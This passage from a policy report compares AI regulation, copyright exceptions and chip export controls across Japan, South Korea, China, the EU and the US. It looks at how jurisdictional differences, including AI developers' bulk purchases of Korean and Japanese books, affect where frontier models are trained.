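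Either company would also face rules outside Asia. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the Korean threshold. The cluster of 100,000 chips would pass that in about 28 hours. The provider must then evaluate the model and report serious incidents, according to a 2024 draft report in which the Cabinet Office weighed foreign rules for Japan. California's law on frontier models uses the same threshold as South Korea's, 10^26 FLOP. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained such a model, and the definition doesn't mention where the training took place.

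The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million, or about 30,000 times South Korea's maximum fine. A developer that already prepares evaluations and incident reports for the EU has done much of the work for South Korea, and probably for Japan.

| | Compute threshold | What triggers the main duties | What developers must do | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
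|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, current Act | None | Using AI in business | Cooperate with government policy | Cabinet Office | None |
| Japan, November 2026 draft | Performance test, not yet set | Use of the service in Japan | Take safety measures, report serious harm, answer inquiries | National government | Reportedly 100 million yen; not confirmed |
| South Korea | 10^26 FLOP, with other criteria | Effect on Korean users or market; possibly also development in the country | Manage risks, send in results, label outputs, appoint a representative | Science ministry | 30 million won, after the grace period |
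| China | None | Public service in mainland China; for network security and ethics review, activity there | Pass a security assessment, file the service and algorithm, label outputs | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Depends on the law broken; also suspension or blocking |
| European Union | 10^25 FLOP | Offering the model on the EU market | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
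| California | 10^26 FLOP | Having trained such a model | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |

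## Legal routes for using the differences between countries

A developer can use the differences between these laws in four main ways. It can copy works in a lenient country and serve users elsewhere, buy works in a strict country and scan them abroad, build on a dataset or model that somebody else made, or have a subsidiary or contractor do the copying. Each route can protect some copies from legal claims while leaving others open to them.

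### Copying in one country and serving users in another

Suppose an American developer rents servers in Tokyo, copies the Seoul novelist's book there along with millions of others, and offers the finished chatbot in Seoul, Munich and New York. Article 30-4 covers the Tokyo copies. The developer's nationality does not matter, but the location of its servers probably does. Japan's General Understanding of 2024 leaves the choice of law to the courts, and Okamoto and Yoshikawa (2024), in *Is Japan still a machine learning paradise?*, list the facts that make Japanese law more likely to apply under it:

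- The program that collects training data runs on a server in Japan and copies works there.
- The model runs on a server in Japan and generates protected works there.
- An online service sends content that includes protected works to users in Japan.

A developer that collects its data and trains in Virginia probably cannot rely on Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, even if all its engineers work in Tokyo. Using a foreign server also doesn't exempt it from Japanese law if its chatbot reproduces a Japanese novel for a reader in Osaka.

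Getty Images sued Stability AI, the London company behind Stable Diffusion, in 2023 for training on its pictures. Getty dropped that claim during the trial in June 2025 because it lacked evidence that anyone had trained the model in the United Kingdom, even though Stability has its head office there. In August 2025 it took the training claim to a federal court in California, so the dispute over copying outside Britain continued in another court. The English judge ruled in November 2025 on a separate claim about the finished model, which matters for developers who import finished models.

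**GEMA v OpenAI.** In the same month a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society, over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT had reproduced them in response to simple prompts. The court held that the models contained copies of the lyrics, that the German exception for text and data mining did not cover these memorised copies, and that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible for the outputs. It was a first-instance ruling, open to appeal. The finding on outputs would also apply to a model trained in Tokyo, because users in Germany saw the lyrics.

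Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs. Recital 106, part of the Act's preamble, extends this to every provider "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training took place, so that no company gains an advantage in Europe by training under a looser law. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

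It is unclear whether this duty covers copying outside the EU. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not itself create a duty, and EU copyright law does not ordinarily cover copying in Tokyo. A developer could argue that a policy to comply with EU copyright law need not cover copies that this law does not govern. The Commission's voluntary code of practice resolves this question for companies that signed its copyright chapter, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They promised to respect robots.txt, not to bypass paywalls when they crawl, and to avoid known pirate sites.

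If the Seoul novelist has marked her website as off limits for training, Japanese law still allows a developer in Tokyo to train on it. If the developer also sells the model in Europe, the European Commission could investigate it for breaching the AI Act's duty to respect such opt-outs, though the novelist cannot enforce that duty in court herself. Developers therefore get the full benefit of Article 30-4 only if they stay out of the European market, which few frontier developers do.

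Making a copy in the United States first can also undermine the plan, because American courts have held that when someone infringes by copying a work there and then exploits that copy abroad, the copyright owner can claim the foreign profits too. An engineer who downloads a pirated library in California and then sends it to Tokyo could therefore expose the company to a much larger claim than for the download alone.

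### Korean books on American scanners

In the other direction, a developer can buy books in a country with strict copying rules and scan them somewhere more lenient. In October 2026, for example, the Korean daily JoongAng Ilbo (中央日報) used shipping records to trace about 80 tonnes of new Korean-language books to Anthropic, in an article its Japanese edition titled *AI企業が「図書ハンティング」…韓国語の書籍80トンがアンソロピックに渡る（1）*. Woongjin Booxen, South Korea's largest book wholesaler, had shipped them from Busan to Long Beach, Los Angeles and Tacoma in five consignments between March 2025 and June 2026.

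Further records brought the total weight of Korean-language books Anthropic bought to 165.69 tonnes, according to 中央日報's *アンソロピックが購入した韓国語の書籍、さらに80トンあった*. At an estimated 400 grams a book, that is about 410,000 volumes, as many as one copy of every new title published in South Korea over six or seven years. At 600 grams a book, it would be about 276,000.

The buyer on the shipping records was Better World Books, a bookseller that Anthropic had hired to obtain and deliver books. Woongjin Booxen told Newsis, in *美 AI업체 한국어책 대량 구입 시도, 왜?* (2026), that it had signed a contract with Anthropic in 2024 and supplied books in 2025, but would not disclose how many. It had regarded the deal as an ordinary export sale because AI training was still unfamiliar. The shipping records also show 864 boxes leaving in June 2026, after the 2025 supply the company described.

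The evidence that Anthropic trained on these books is strong but indirect. Documents from the authors' lawsuit against Anthropic describe Project Panama, its programme for buying paper books in bulk and scanning them. The Korea Daily's *Anthropic Used Books* (2026) reports that Better World Books sent the books to a scanning company, Datamation, which cut off the spines, scanned the pages, sent Anthropic the files and threw away the paper. It says Anthropic then converted the files into tokens, the small units of text that a model trains on.

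Datamation estimated that it could scan between 500,000 and 2 million books in six months. At that rate, the Korean books would take between five weeks and five months. Two European shipments totalling about 26 tonnes went directly from Better World Books' British branch to Datamation in early 2026. The claim that Anthropic scanned the Korean books and trained on them is an inference from how it handled its other purchases. The inference is good because Anthropic had hired this supplier for this work, but it does not establish which Korean titles ended up in which model.

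Korean coverage often combined this trade with an older one. EconoTimes' *Korean Authors' Books Appear on Anthropic Copyright Settlement List* (2026) concerns 21 English-language editions of Korean books on the list of works in the American settlement. Those were pirated downloads. The settlement does not cover the 410,000 volumes because they were bought lawfully.

Several bulk orders came from companies that nobody has tied to Anthropic. Kyobo Book Centre, the largest bookstore chain, said ten overseas companies had each asked for single copies of about 100,000 titles since early 2026 (Lee 2026, *Publishers seek safeguards over suspected AI book-buying spree*). Kyobo turned them down. One buyer said its contract allowed it to describe the final recipient only as a data company (Song 2026, *Kyobo rejects suspicious 100,000-book order amid AI copyright fears*).

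The Korea Daily's *used books* (2026) describes an Arizona distributor that sought to buy books by the container load from second-hand booksellers in Seoul. The distributor excluded comics and children's books, did not mind damaged covers, and told a reporter that unique titles mattered more than quantity. It said it was buying because American demand for Korean books was growing, but a shop with Korean readers would presumably want several copies of the popular ones. The distributor met the online bookseller Yes24 in August and then stopped replying.

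### Why Korean law did not stop the sale

Copyright owners control the first sale of each copy of a book. South Korea's Copyright Act then lets the buyer resell it, so Woongjin Booxen needed no publisher's permission to export the books, which nobody copied before they reached Tacoma. In *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that buyers may also resell in the United States copies lawfully made abroad.

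Anthropic scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the June 2025 ruling that scanning books it had bought, and training on them, was fair use. 비즈한국's *U.S. Court Rules 'Physical Book Scanning' for AI Training is 'Legal'* predicted that the ruling would have a large effect on Korean publishers, who had been asking for payment. If Anthropic had scanned the same books in Seoul, it would have had to rely on Korea's fair use clause, and the culture ministry's guide includes examples in which a company buys every copy and its use is still not fair use.

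Publishers answer that a book's price covers owning and reading it and does not automatically include commercial AI training. *AI 학습 자료와 저작권 논란* (Busan Ilbo, 2026) makes this argument but acknowledges that no clear standard determines whether the buyer owes an additional fee. Publishers are right that buying a copy never transfers the reproduction right, but for books scanned in the United States, an American court would have to accept their argument. One American trial judge has already accepted the contrary view, though a higher court could disagree with him.

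### Japan and Taiwan

Anthropic bought books in Japan in much the same way. Its court documents list a supplier called "Nippan Japan". *Japanese publishers reportedly outraged after domestic company admits to selling large volumes* (Amber V, 2026) relays a newspaper report that a subsidiary of the distributor Nippan sold books to Anthropic between December 2024 and December 2025. Nippan said it had not understood that the books were for AI training.

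Entangled Text's *380-publisher Japanese group presses Nippan over out-of-print books sold to Anthropic* (2026) reports that Nippan had shipped everything on a list from Anthropic, including many out-of-print titles. The Yomiuri Shimbun put the sale at tens of thousands of books. On 24 November the publishers' association asked Nippan to find out from Anthropic whether it had trained on the books, and to open an inquiry desk for authors.

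The Korean technology site KORIT, in *韓国の図書大量海外流出に* (2026), estimates that several hundred tonnes of books have been shipped from Japan and Taiwan. At 400 grams a book, even 200 tonnes would be 500,000 volumes, many more than were in the Nippan sale. Either other sellers shipped most of them or the estimate is too high. The evidence for Japan and Taiwan is weaker than for South Korea, where reporters could add up individual shipments.

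The Japanese purchases also make it unlikely that copyright law determined where Anthropic scanned. Japan's Article 30-4 would have allowed it to scan the same books in Tokyo, with more certainty than American fair use offers. Anthropic shipped books to the United States from Japan, where the law is lenient, from South Korea, where it is strict, and from Europe. It more likely scanned in the United States because it already had a contractor there.

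### The response in South Korea

The first response was to refuse sales, with Woongjin Booxen telling Newsis that it would turn down orders that could end up with AI companies. Refusal helps only if every wholesaler and second-hand shop does the same, and a buyer can conceal its identity by ordering through a distributor. The Korean Publishers Association began surveying booksellers about bulk orders and planned to ask the government and the National Assembly for stronger legislation. By 21 October, a rival body, the Korean Publishers Society, had gathered support from more than 240 organisations and 702 authors, translators and others for an appeal for fair compensation.

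The South Korean government's response has been modest. The Literature Translation Institute of Korea, a public body, notified the authors on the American settlement list and offered them legal support. The culture ministry was already preparing standard contracts for AI training before the story broke. A new Korean law would be hard to apply to scanning done in the United States, but it could apply to companies that offer a chatbot in South Korea, for instance by making them disclose their training data. Park Jung-in, a copyright specialist at Duksung Women's University, called for something similar, telling Lee that rights holders need a way to check where training data came from and how developers used it.

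The publishers have also tried to create a market. In November their association agreed with AIWORKS, an AI testing company, to turn books into training data with the owners' consent. On 8 December the association announced that a trading platform, AI PubData, would open the following Monday (Park, 2026, *Platform for trading AI training books to open next week*). Companies must submit a plan for using the books before negotiating with each publisher. About 300 publishers have joined. The association recommends charging at least 30 times the retail price, while books sold for training through Google currently sell for about 15 times retail on average.

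The association had meant to open the platform in 2027. It moved the date forward partly because government funding proved hard to secure.

### What a book costs

The prices on that platform allow a rough comparison. Park's example is a book that retails for 21,090 won, or $16. Scanning might cost another $10. That figure is an assumption and probably too high for a process that cuts off the spine and feeds the loose pages through a machine. A container holds 50,000 to 80,000 books, according to the Korea Daily, so even at $5,000 a container, sea freight would add at most 10 cents a book. Buying and scanning the book therefore costs about $26.

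The Anthropic settlement comes to $3,109 for each of its 482,460 works, before lawyers' fees. For the full 410,000 volumes, the costs would be:

| How the developer obtains the books | Per book | 410,000 books |
|---|---|---|
| Buys and scans them | $26 | $10.7 million |
| Licenses them at 15 times retail | $240 | $98 million |
| Licenses them at 30 times retail | $480 | $197 million |
| Pays the settlement rate | $3,109 | $1.27 billion |

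Buying and scanning a book costs about 1/120 of the settlement rate. If scanning cost $50 instead of $10, the total would still be about 1/47 of that rate. So buying paper books was a cheap way for Anthropic to avoid the problem that pirated books had caused.

The choice between scanning and licensing depends on the risk that a higher court rejects the fair use ruling. Scanning saves $214 a book over a licence at 15 times retail. If losing meant paying $3,109 a book, licensing would have the lower expected cost for a developer that put its chance of losing above about 7%.

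A Korean-language book would probably not earn its author $3,109 in an American court. The settlement covered only works registered with the U.S. Copyright Office, and its size reflected statutory damages, which American law sets at $750 to $150,000 per work without requiring proof of loss. Foreign authors can sue without registering, but they cannot get statutory damages unless they registered in time, and few Korean-language books are likely to be registered. Owners of unregistered books could claim the infringer's profits, which are hard to trace to one book among millions, or their own loss, which might be the $240 licence fee. A developer that scans without a licence and loses in court might pay roughly what the licence would have cost, plus its own legal fees.

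This weakens the platform's bargaining position. The publishers' association sold about 1.5 billion won of training rights in 2025. At 15 times the example price, that would cover about 4,700 books, little more than 1% of the number shipped to America. Google does pay, so some developers evidently value clean files or certainty about rights. But the new market may also lead developers to copy books abroad, because it weakens a fair use defence much more for copying in Seoul than for scanning in the United States.

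### Using a dataset or model built elsewhere

A developer can start from a dataset or model that somebody else has made instead of copying the works itself. A dataset is of limited use for this, because downloading it to Seoul makes new copies under Korean law. The developer can avoid this by leaving the dataset in Tokyo, training the model there, and bringing home only the weights. Using an open model that somebody else trained also avoids this problem and takes less work.

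Training a model abroad and importing it into Britain can still lead to a copyright claim. English law treats an imported article as infringing if making it in Britain would have infringed, so that importers cannot escape copyright by manufacturing abroad. Getty relied on this rule in its claim over Stable Diffusion. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed that an "article" could be intangible, such as a file of weights, but she rejected the claim because the model had never stored Getty's pictures. It was therefore not an infringing copy, regardless of how much copying had gone into making it. Getty received permission to appeal on this point in December 2025.

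The Munich court's view of memorised lyrics leads to a different result for some models. If the weights contain a song, putting them on a server in Germany copies the song there, wherever the model was trained. The two courts looked at different models and different evidence, so they may not disagree much about the law. It is much safer to import an image model that reproduces no identifiable photograph than a language model that reproduces lyrics.

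Japan and South Korea have import rules like the English one. In both countries, importing an object for distribution is infringement if making it in the country at the time of import would have been infringement. A Korean publisher could argue that this rule covers a model trained in Tokyo, because the training might not have been fair use in Seoul. The developer would reply that a downloaded file is not an "object", and that weights are not a copy unless they contain the work. Those are good arguments, but anyone who distributes imported weights in South Korea still faces a legal risk.

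The EU AI Act limits this route further. It exempts many freely released models from some documentation duties, but their providers still need a copyright policy. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Light fine-tuning uses far less, but the examples a developer collects for it are new copies, and the developer needs a legal basis for them in each country where it makes them.

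### Subsidiaries and contractors

A Korean developer could set up a subsidiary in Tokyo to collect data and train the model, then receive the weights from it. Under copyright law, this adds little to renting a server in Japan, but a separate company makes it easier to prove that the copying happened there. If a publisher alleged that somebody had also downloaded the books in Seoul, the developer could use the subsidiary's contracts, logs and staff as evidence.

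The protection disappears if staff at the parent company download the dataset to check it, since they are then making copies in their own country. Using a contractor does not necessarily transfer the legal risk either. ROSS Intelligence lost in a US appeals court even though contractors had written its training memos.

Contractors can make a developer harder to identify. The overseas buyers that approached Kyobo were intermediaries, and one would not name its customer. A data company in Tokyo can also work for a foreign developer without publishing anything, because Japan's disclosure code exempts contractors that handle one part of development.

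A developer that does all its copying at home can also cite foreign law when it argues for permissive rules there. In a 2023 submission to the U.S. Copyright Office, Meta argued that countries around the world had adopted exceptions for data mining or fair use to encourage investment, and named South Korea as an example. The JoongAng Ilbo's October column objected that American companies were using Korean law to justify unlicensed training. No Korean court has ruled that such training is fair use.

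## Where frontier models are trained and what decides it

Copyright law does not decide where developers train AI models. Few countries leave developers as free to copy as Japan does, yet Japan has a very small share of the world's AI computing power. The United States has about three-quarters, though its courts have yet to settle whether training is lawful.

### What the data measure

No public dataset records where each large training run took place. The available datasets count models by the developer's home country, or chips by location or owner.

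Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. These counts give a cheap model the same weight as a frontier model. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) includes only systems trained with at least 10^23 FLOP, but that is a thousandth of the level at which South Korea's safety duty begins, and a training run that size can cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

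Poleg, who charts AI statistics on his website, instead adds up the estimated compute used to train each model. His data come from a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. As of August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all the frontier training compute in the database.

Counting chips gives a similar result. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the United States has about 75% of the performance of known AI clusters and China 15%, while Japan, long a leader in conventional supercomputers, plays a marginal role. According to a newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records and Chinese chip production, 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

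The Chinese figures are the least certain. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat China's share of the known clusters as a lower bound, because it includes only verified systems. Customs records can miss smuggled chips, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The middle estimate is about a third of China's total compute. If the customs-based count missed all of those chips, China's share would be about 15% instead of 10%, still far below the American share.

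The chips used to train a model may belong to a company from a third country. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold about 71% of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. If a Chinese company trains a model in Malaysia on chips rented from an American cloud provider, the model counts as Chinese, the computing capacity as Malaysian and the chips as American property. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found similar gaps between company nationality and location in other parts of the industry. Companies based in Switzerland are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts only one.

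### The three countries in the data

China is clearly second. Its main developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.AI. A state programme begun in 2022 steers data centres towards inland provinces with cheaper power. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia runs on the company's own Ascend chips, and Epoch AI estimates that it has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre. Three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres are in China, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

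South Korea makes more models than its computing capacity would suggest. Naver, LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage all train their own, and the government pays for part of the work through its project to build independent foundation models. Samsung owns the 21st most powerful machine on the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers that owners enter voluntarily (Balci 2026, *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*). But *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), lists South Korea among the American allies with no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. That may change, since Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* reports that companies have announced sites there of 3 gigawatts and 1 gigawatt.

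Japan's developers include NTT, Sakana AI and SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions. The economy ministry subsidises their computing costs, and the state-backed supercomputer ABCI 3.0 ranks 16th on the TOP500. Japan is not in the top three in the Stanford count, although it has had a copyright exception for data analysis since 2010.

### Power, money, staff and customers

Carnegie's researchers built a financial model of a data centre that uses 100 megawatts, which is large but no longer big enough for frontier training. Over its life it would be worth about $10 billion. They then changed one condition at a time to see how much value an American site would gain or lose:

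| Change | Effect on lifetime value |
|---|---|
| It opens 18 months late | −$877 million |
| It opens a year late | −$543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | −$441 million |
| It loses typical state tax breaks | −$338 million |
| Servers from Taiwan face a 20% tariff | −$172 million |
| It earns 5% more revenue | About +$850 million |

Time matters most because the data centre earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Electricity matters less than people tend to assume, since it costs under a tenth of revenue at American prices. Cheap land and labour make little difference because most of the construction budget goes on chips and other IT equipment, which cost about the same everywhere.

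Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that projects take 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States and 40 months in South Korea, where more than half of recent grid upgrades have run late. One transmission line to the Seoul region is eight years behind schedule. They did not model Japan or China. Residents around Tokyo, which has most of Japan's data centres, increasingly oppose new ones and want rules on noise, heat and fuel safety, according to CNA's *Japan's data centre boom faces growing revolt from urban residents* (2026).

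The model's results are tentative because much of the relevant information is private, and its ranking of causes is more reliable than any single figure. Copyright was not among the causes tested, but its cost can be compared using the book prices from the previous section. Licences at 15 times retail for the roughly 482,000 books in the Anthropic settlement would cost about $116 million, less than the $178 million cost of a three-month delay at one site of this size.

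**Capital.** Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web (2026). China's total is larger when state funding is included. Still, most of the companies able to pay for a frontier training run are American, and building at home is the simplest option for them.

**Staff.** Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the United States also has by far the most AI researchers, although the number moving there has fallen 89% since 2017. Staff probably affect where a company has its offices more than where it trains its models, because engineers can run a cluster from another continent.

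**Customers.** Revenue affects a data centre's value more than any cost does, but customers care more about where a model answers their questions than where it was trained. A nearby server replies faster, and some countries require data to stay within their borders. A company might therefore build a data centre in Tokyo to serve Japanese users while still training in Texas.

**Security.** In the Carnegie model, the United Arab Emirates is the most attractive of ten countries, ahead of the United States, but a long war with Iran would push it down to sixth because of delays, shipping problems and insurance. Iran has threatened OpenAI's planned data centre in the Emirates. A developer worried about a missile strike would give little weight to the legal terms.

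### American chips and Chinese companies abroad

Chips cost about the same everywhere, but not everyone can buy them. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it has repeatedly tightened the rules. Chinese developers have responded mainly by buying chips from Huawei, smuggling restricted chips, and using chips in other countries.

Huawei has become the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. But Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and without foreign memory chips that share could fall to about 1% by 2028. Trade records suggest that some chips are smuggled into China through Malaysia. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion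 of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

Using chips abroad was easier, because American controls covered shipments to China but did not clearly cover a Chinese company renting a server elsewhere. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that sold Chinese customers computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American prosecutors are investigating whether it also diverted Nvidia chips to China. Earlier US guidance dealt with Chinese companies buying chips through overseas subsidiaries but let existing data centres keep running, according to The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?*.

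The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026 with an interim final rule. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around the existing controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

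"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, and about 760 of them reach the limit. Running continuously, those chips would need more than four years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Without a licence from the Commerce Department, a Chinese company can still rent enough chips abroad to adapt a model, but not enough to train a frontier model in a useful time.

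Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster calls some of the department's statements about the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but buyers based in the United States can qualify for an exclusion. Japan and South Korea are not on that list.

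Chinese developers have more to gain than American ones from copying training data in Tokyo, because Chinese law gives them less to rely on. But they cannot easily rent enough American chips there, because the November rule depends on where the customer is headquartered, not where the server is.

The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its controls on exporting the weights of some models. An American company can now train a model in Virginia and run it in Osaka without facing those controls.

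### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries also proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the national list of controlled exports. The draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to the state newspaper Global Times in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

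China's proposed export bans cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. Models with 2 trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading abilities, could need an export licence. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models above that size, though the draft does not name any models.

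The draft covers putting a restricted model on servers overseas, but not access through a website, app or API. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft also excludes technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports and for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad. A developer in Beijing could therefore sell a model's answers to customers in Seoul without permission, but might need permission to move the model to a server in Malaysia.

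The commerce ministry said one reason for the revision was to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself. It called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft came out.

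US and Chinese rules together leave a Chinese frontier developer little choice of where to train, and copyright law has little influence on the decision. If the developer wants to train abroad on American chips, it probably needs a US licence for the chips and may need a Chinese one for the technology it takes abroad. If it trains at home, it needs neither licence but has to use fewer and slower chips.

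### When moving would pay

An American, Japanese or Korean developer has more freedom, and a simple rule describes its choice. Training abroad pays only if the legal cost it expects to avoid is greater than the cost of moving plus the cost of delay:

p × s × L > M + D

- **L** is what the developer would lose if a court at home ruled against it, and **p** is the chance of that.
- **s** is the share of the loss that moving would avoid. It is below 100% because infringing outputs are still a problem wherever users see them.
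- **M** is the cost of moving, such as new contracts and engineering work.
- **D** is the value lost by starting later.

The best available figure for L is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic paid to settle the authors' lawsuit. The Carnegie model gives a range for D. The 25% chance of losing, the 80% of the loss avoided and the $50 million cost of moving are assumptions.

With these numbers, the legal cost avoided is 25% × 80% × $1.5 billion, or $300 million. That leaves $250 million for delay after paying for the move, which covers about four months. The table gives the legal loss that would justify moving at other delays:

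| Delay | Cost of delay | Delay plus moving | Legal loss needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with servers ready to rent | $0 | $50 million | $250 million |
| 3 months | $178 million | $228 million | $1.1 billion |
| 6 months | $353 million | $403 million | $2.0 billion |
| 1 year | $543 million | $593 million | $3.0 billion |
| 16 months, the gap between the United States and South Korea | About $766 million | About $816 million | $4.1 billion |

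The last row interpolates between Carnegie's figures for 12 and 18 months, and all the delay costs are for an American site of 100 megawatts. A frontier cluster is larger. If the cost of delay grows in proportion to size, a three-month wait for 500 megawatts costs about $890 million, and moving would make sense only if the developer faced a legal loss of at least about $4.7 billion.

A developer can also often avoid the legal risk without moving. Anthropic's settlement was for pirated books, and a company can buy and scan the same number of books for about $13 million, or license them at 15 times the retail price for about $116 million. Either option costs less than a $178 million delay, so it would not make sense to accept the delay to avoid paying for the books. This argument is weaker for web pages, because nobody sells licences to billions of them and their owners are often impossible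 to find.

The settlement figure leaves out the largest legal risk, which is that an American court could order a developer to withdraw a model. A 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month, so six months of lost revenue would be about $1.2 billion, unless the company could run another model on the same servers. A developer that thought such an order likely would have a much better reason to train in Japan, because an American court would have no training copies in the United States to rule on.

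Copyright is most likely to matter in the situation described in the table's first row. A small company that rents a few hundred chips for a few weeks can choose Tokyo as easily as Virginia, if a Japanese provider has chips free. So lenient copyright law may well influence where people assemble datasets, fine-tune models or train small ones. Those runs are numerous but use little of the world's training compute.

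### Has anyone chosen Japan for its copyright law?

There is no direct evidence that a developer trained a frontier model in Japan because of Article 30-4. Companies seldom publish their reasons for choosing a site, so copyright may still have played a part. But Anthropic shipped Japanese books to the United States for scanning, which is evidence against such an influence.

Anthropic may soon have a reason to reconsider where it trains its models. It is in advanced talks with NTT DATA about a data centre of up to 500 megawatts on the coast of Osaka prefecture, according to AiSeek's *NTT Plans Up to 1 Trillion Yen Osaka Hub* (2026), which summarises a Nikkei Asia report. Construction could cost up to 1 trillion yen (about $6.3 billion), not counting most of the chips. The companies expect to sign a contract by March 2027 and open part of the site in 2028. Because connecting to the grid takes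 so long, they plan to power the site at first with alternatives such as fuel cells. The Japanese government has made data centres a strategic industry, and wants public and private investors to put 32.7 trillion yen into them and related fields such as storage batteries by fiscal 2035.

Power, timing and state support are enough to explain the project, and Anthropic may use the site mostly to answer questions from Asian customers instead of training models. Once Anthropic has paid to build in Japan, though, doing some of its copying and training there would add little cost. Article 30-4 might then determine which work goes to Osaka, even if it had nothing to do with the decision to build there.

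### Copyright and the race with China

AI companies have also made a broader argument, that a country with strict copyright law will fall behind. OpenAI told the White House in its March 2025 submission on the AI action plan that if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data while American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Meta's 2023 submission, which the JoongAng Ilbo's column criticised, cited South Korean law for a similar purpose.

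More than 400 actors, directors and musicians wrote to the White House within days of OpenAI's submission, arguing that American leadership in AI must not come at the expense of the country's creative industries. Both sides have money at stake, so it is more useful to check the companies' argument against the evidence.

OpenAI was partly right about China. Chinese law does not give developers free access to data, but no reported judgment has held a company liable for training a large general model. Uncertain law and light enforcement may therefore give Chinese developers something close to free access.

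The prediction that losing fair use would end the race is harder to accept. American companies have about seven times China's computing power, and American technology giants will spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026. The Anthropic settlement is about 0.2% of that. The biggest companies could afford a bill ten times larger, but a start-up could not, so strict copyright law would be more of a problem for competition within the United States than for competition with China.

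OpenAI's one good reply is that a handicap on data could erase the small American lead. American investors spent 23 times as much as Chinese ones in 2025, yet the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on the measure Stanford used in March 2026. Whether a handicap would erase that lead depends on how much worse a model gets when its developer can use only licensed, public-domain and purchased material, which nobody outside the companies can measure well.

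Japan is the strongest counterexample to the view that lenient copyright law is enough to attract AI training. It has had the world's clearest permission to train for most of a decade, yet it has a marginal share of AI computing. The economy ministry's subsidies and the 32.7 trillion yen investment target suggest that the government does not expect copyright law alone to attract data centres. South Korea also does little to support Meta's argument, because its fair use clause leaves developers so unsure of their position that the committee behind item 32 of the country's AI plan wanted an explicit exception.

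These comparisons show that lenient law isn't enough to attract frontier training. They cannot show that it is unnecessary for a country that already has the chips, money and electricity, because no such country has yet closed off training on unlicensed works. If the US Supreme Court rejected fair use for generative models, developers would have to choose between paying rights holders and moving. By the rule above, most would pay for books, music and news, which have sellers, but they would have more reason to consider training in Osaka for the open web.

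## Effects on international safety coordination

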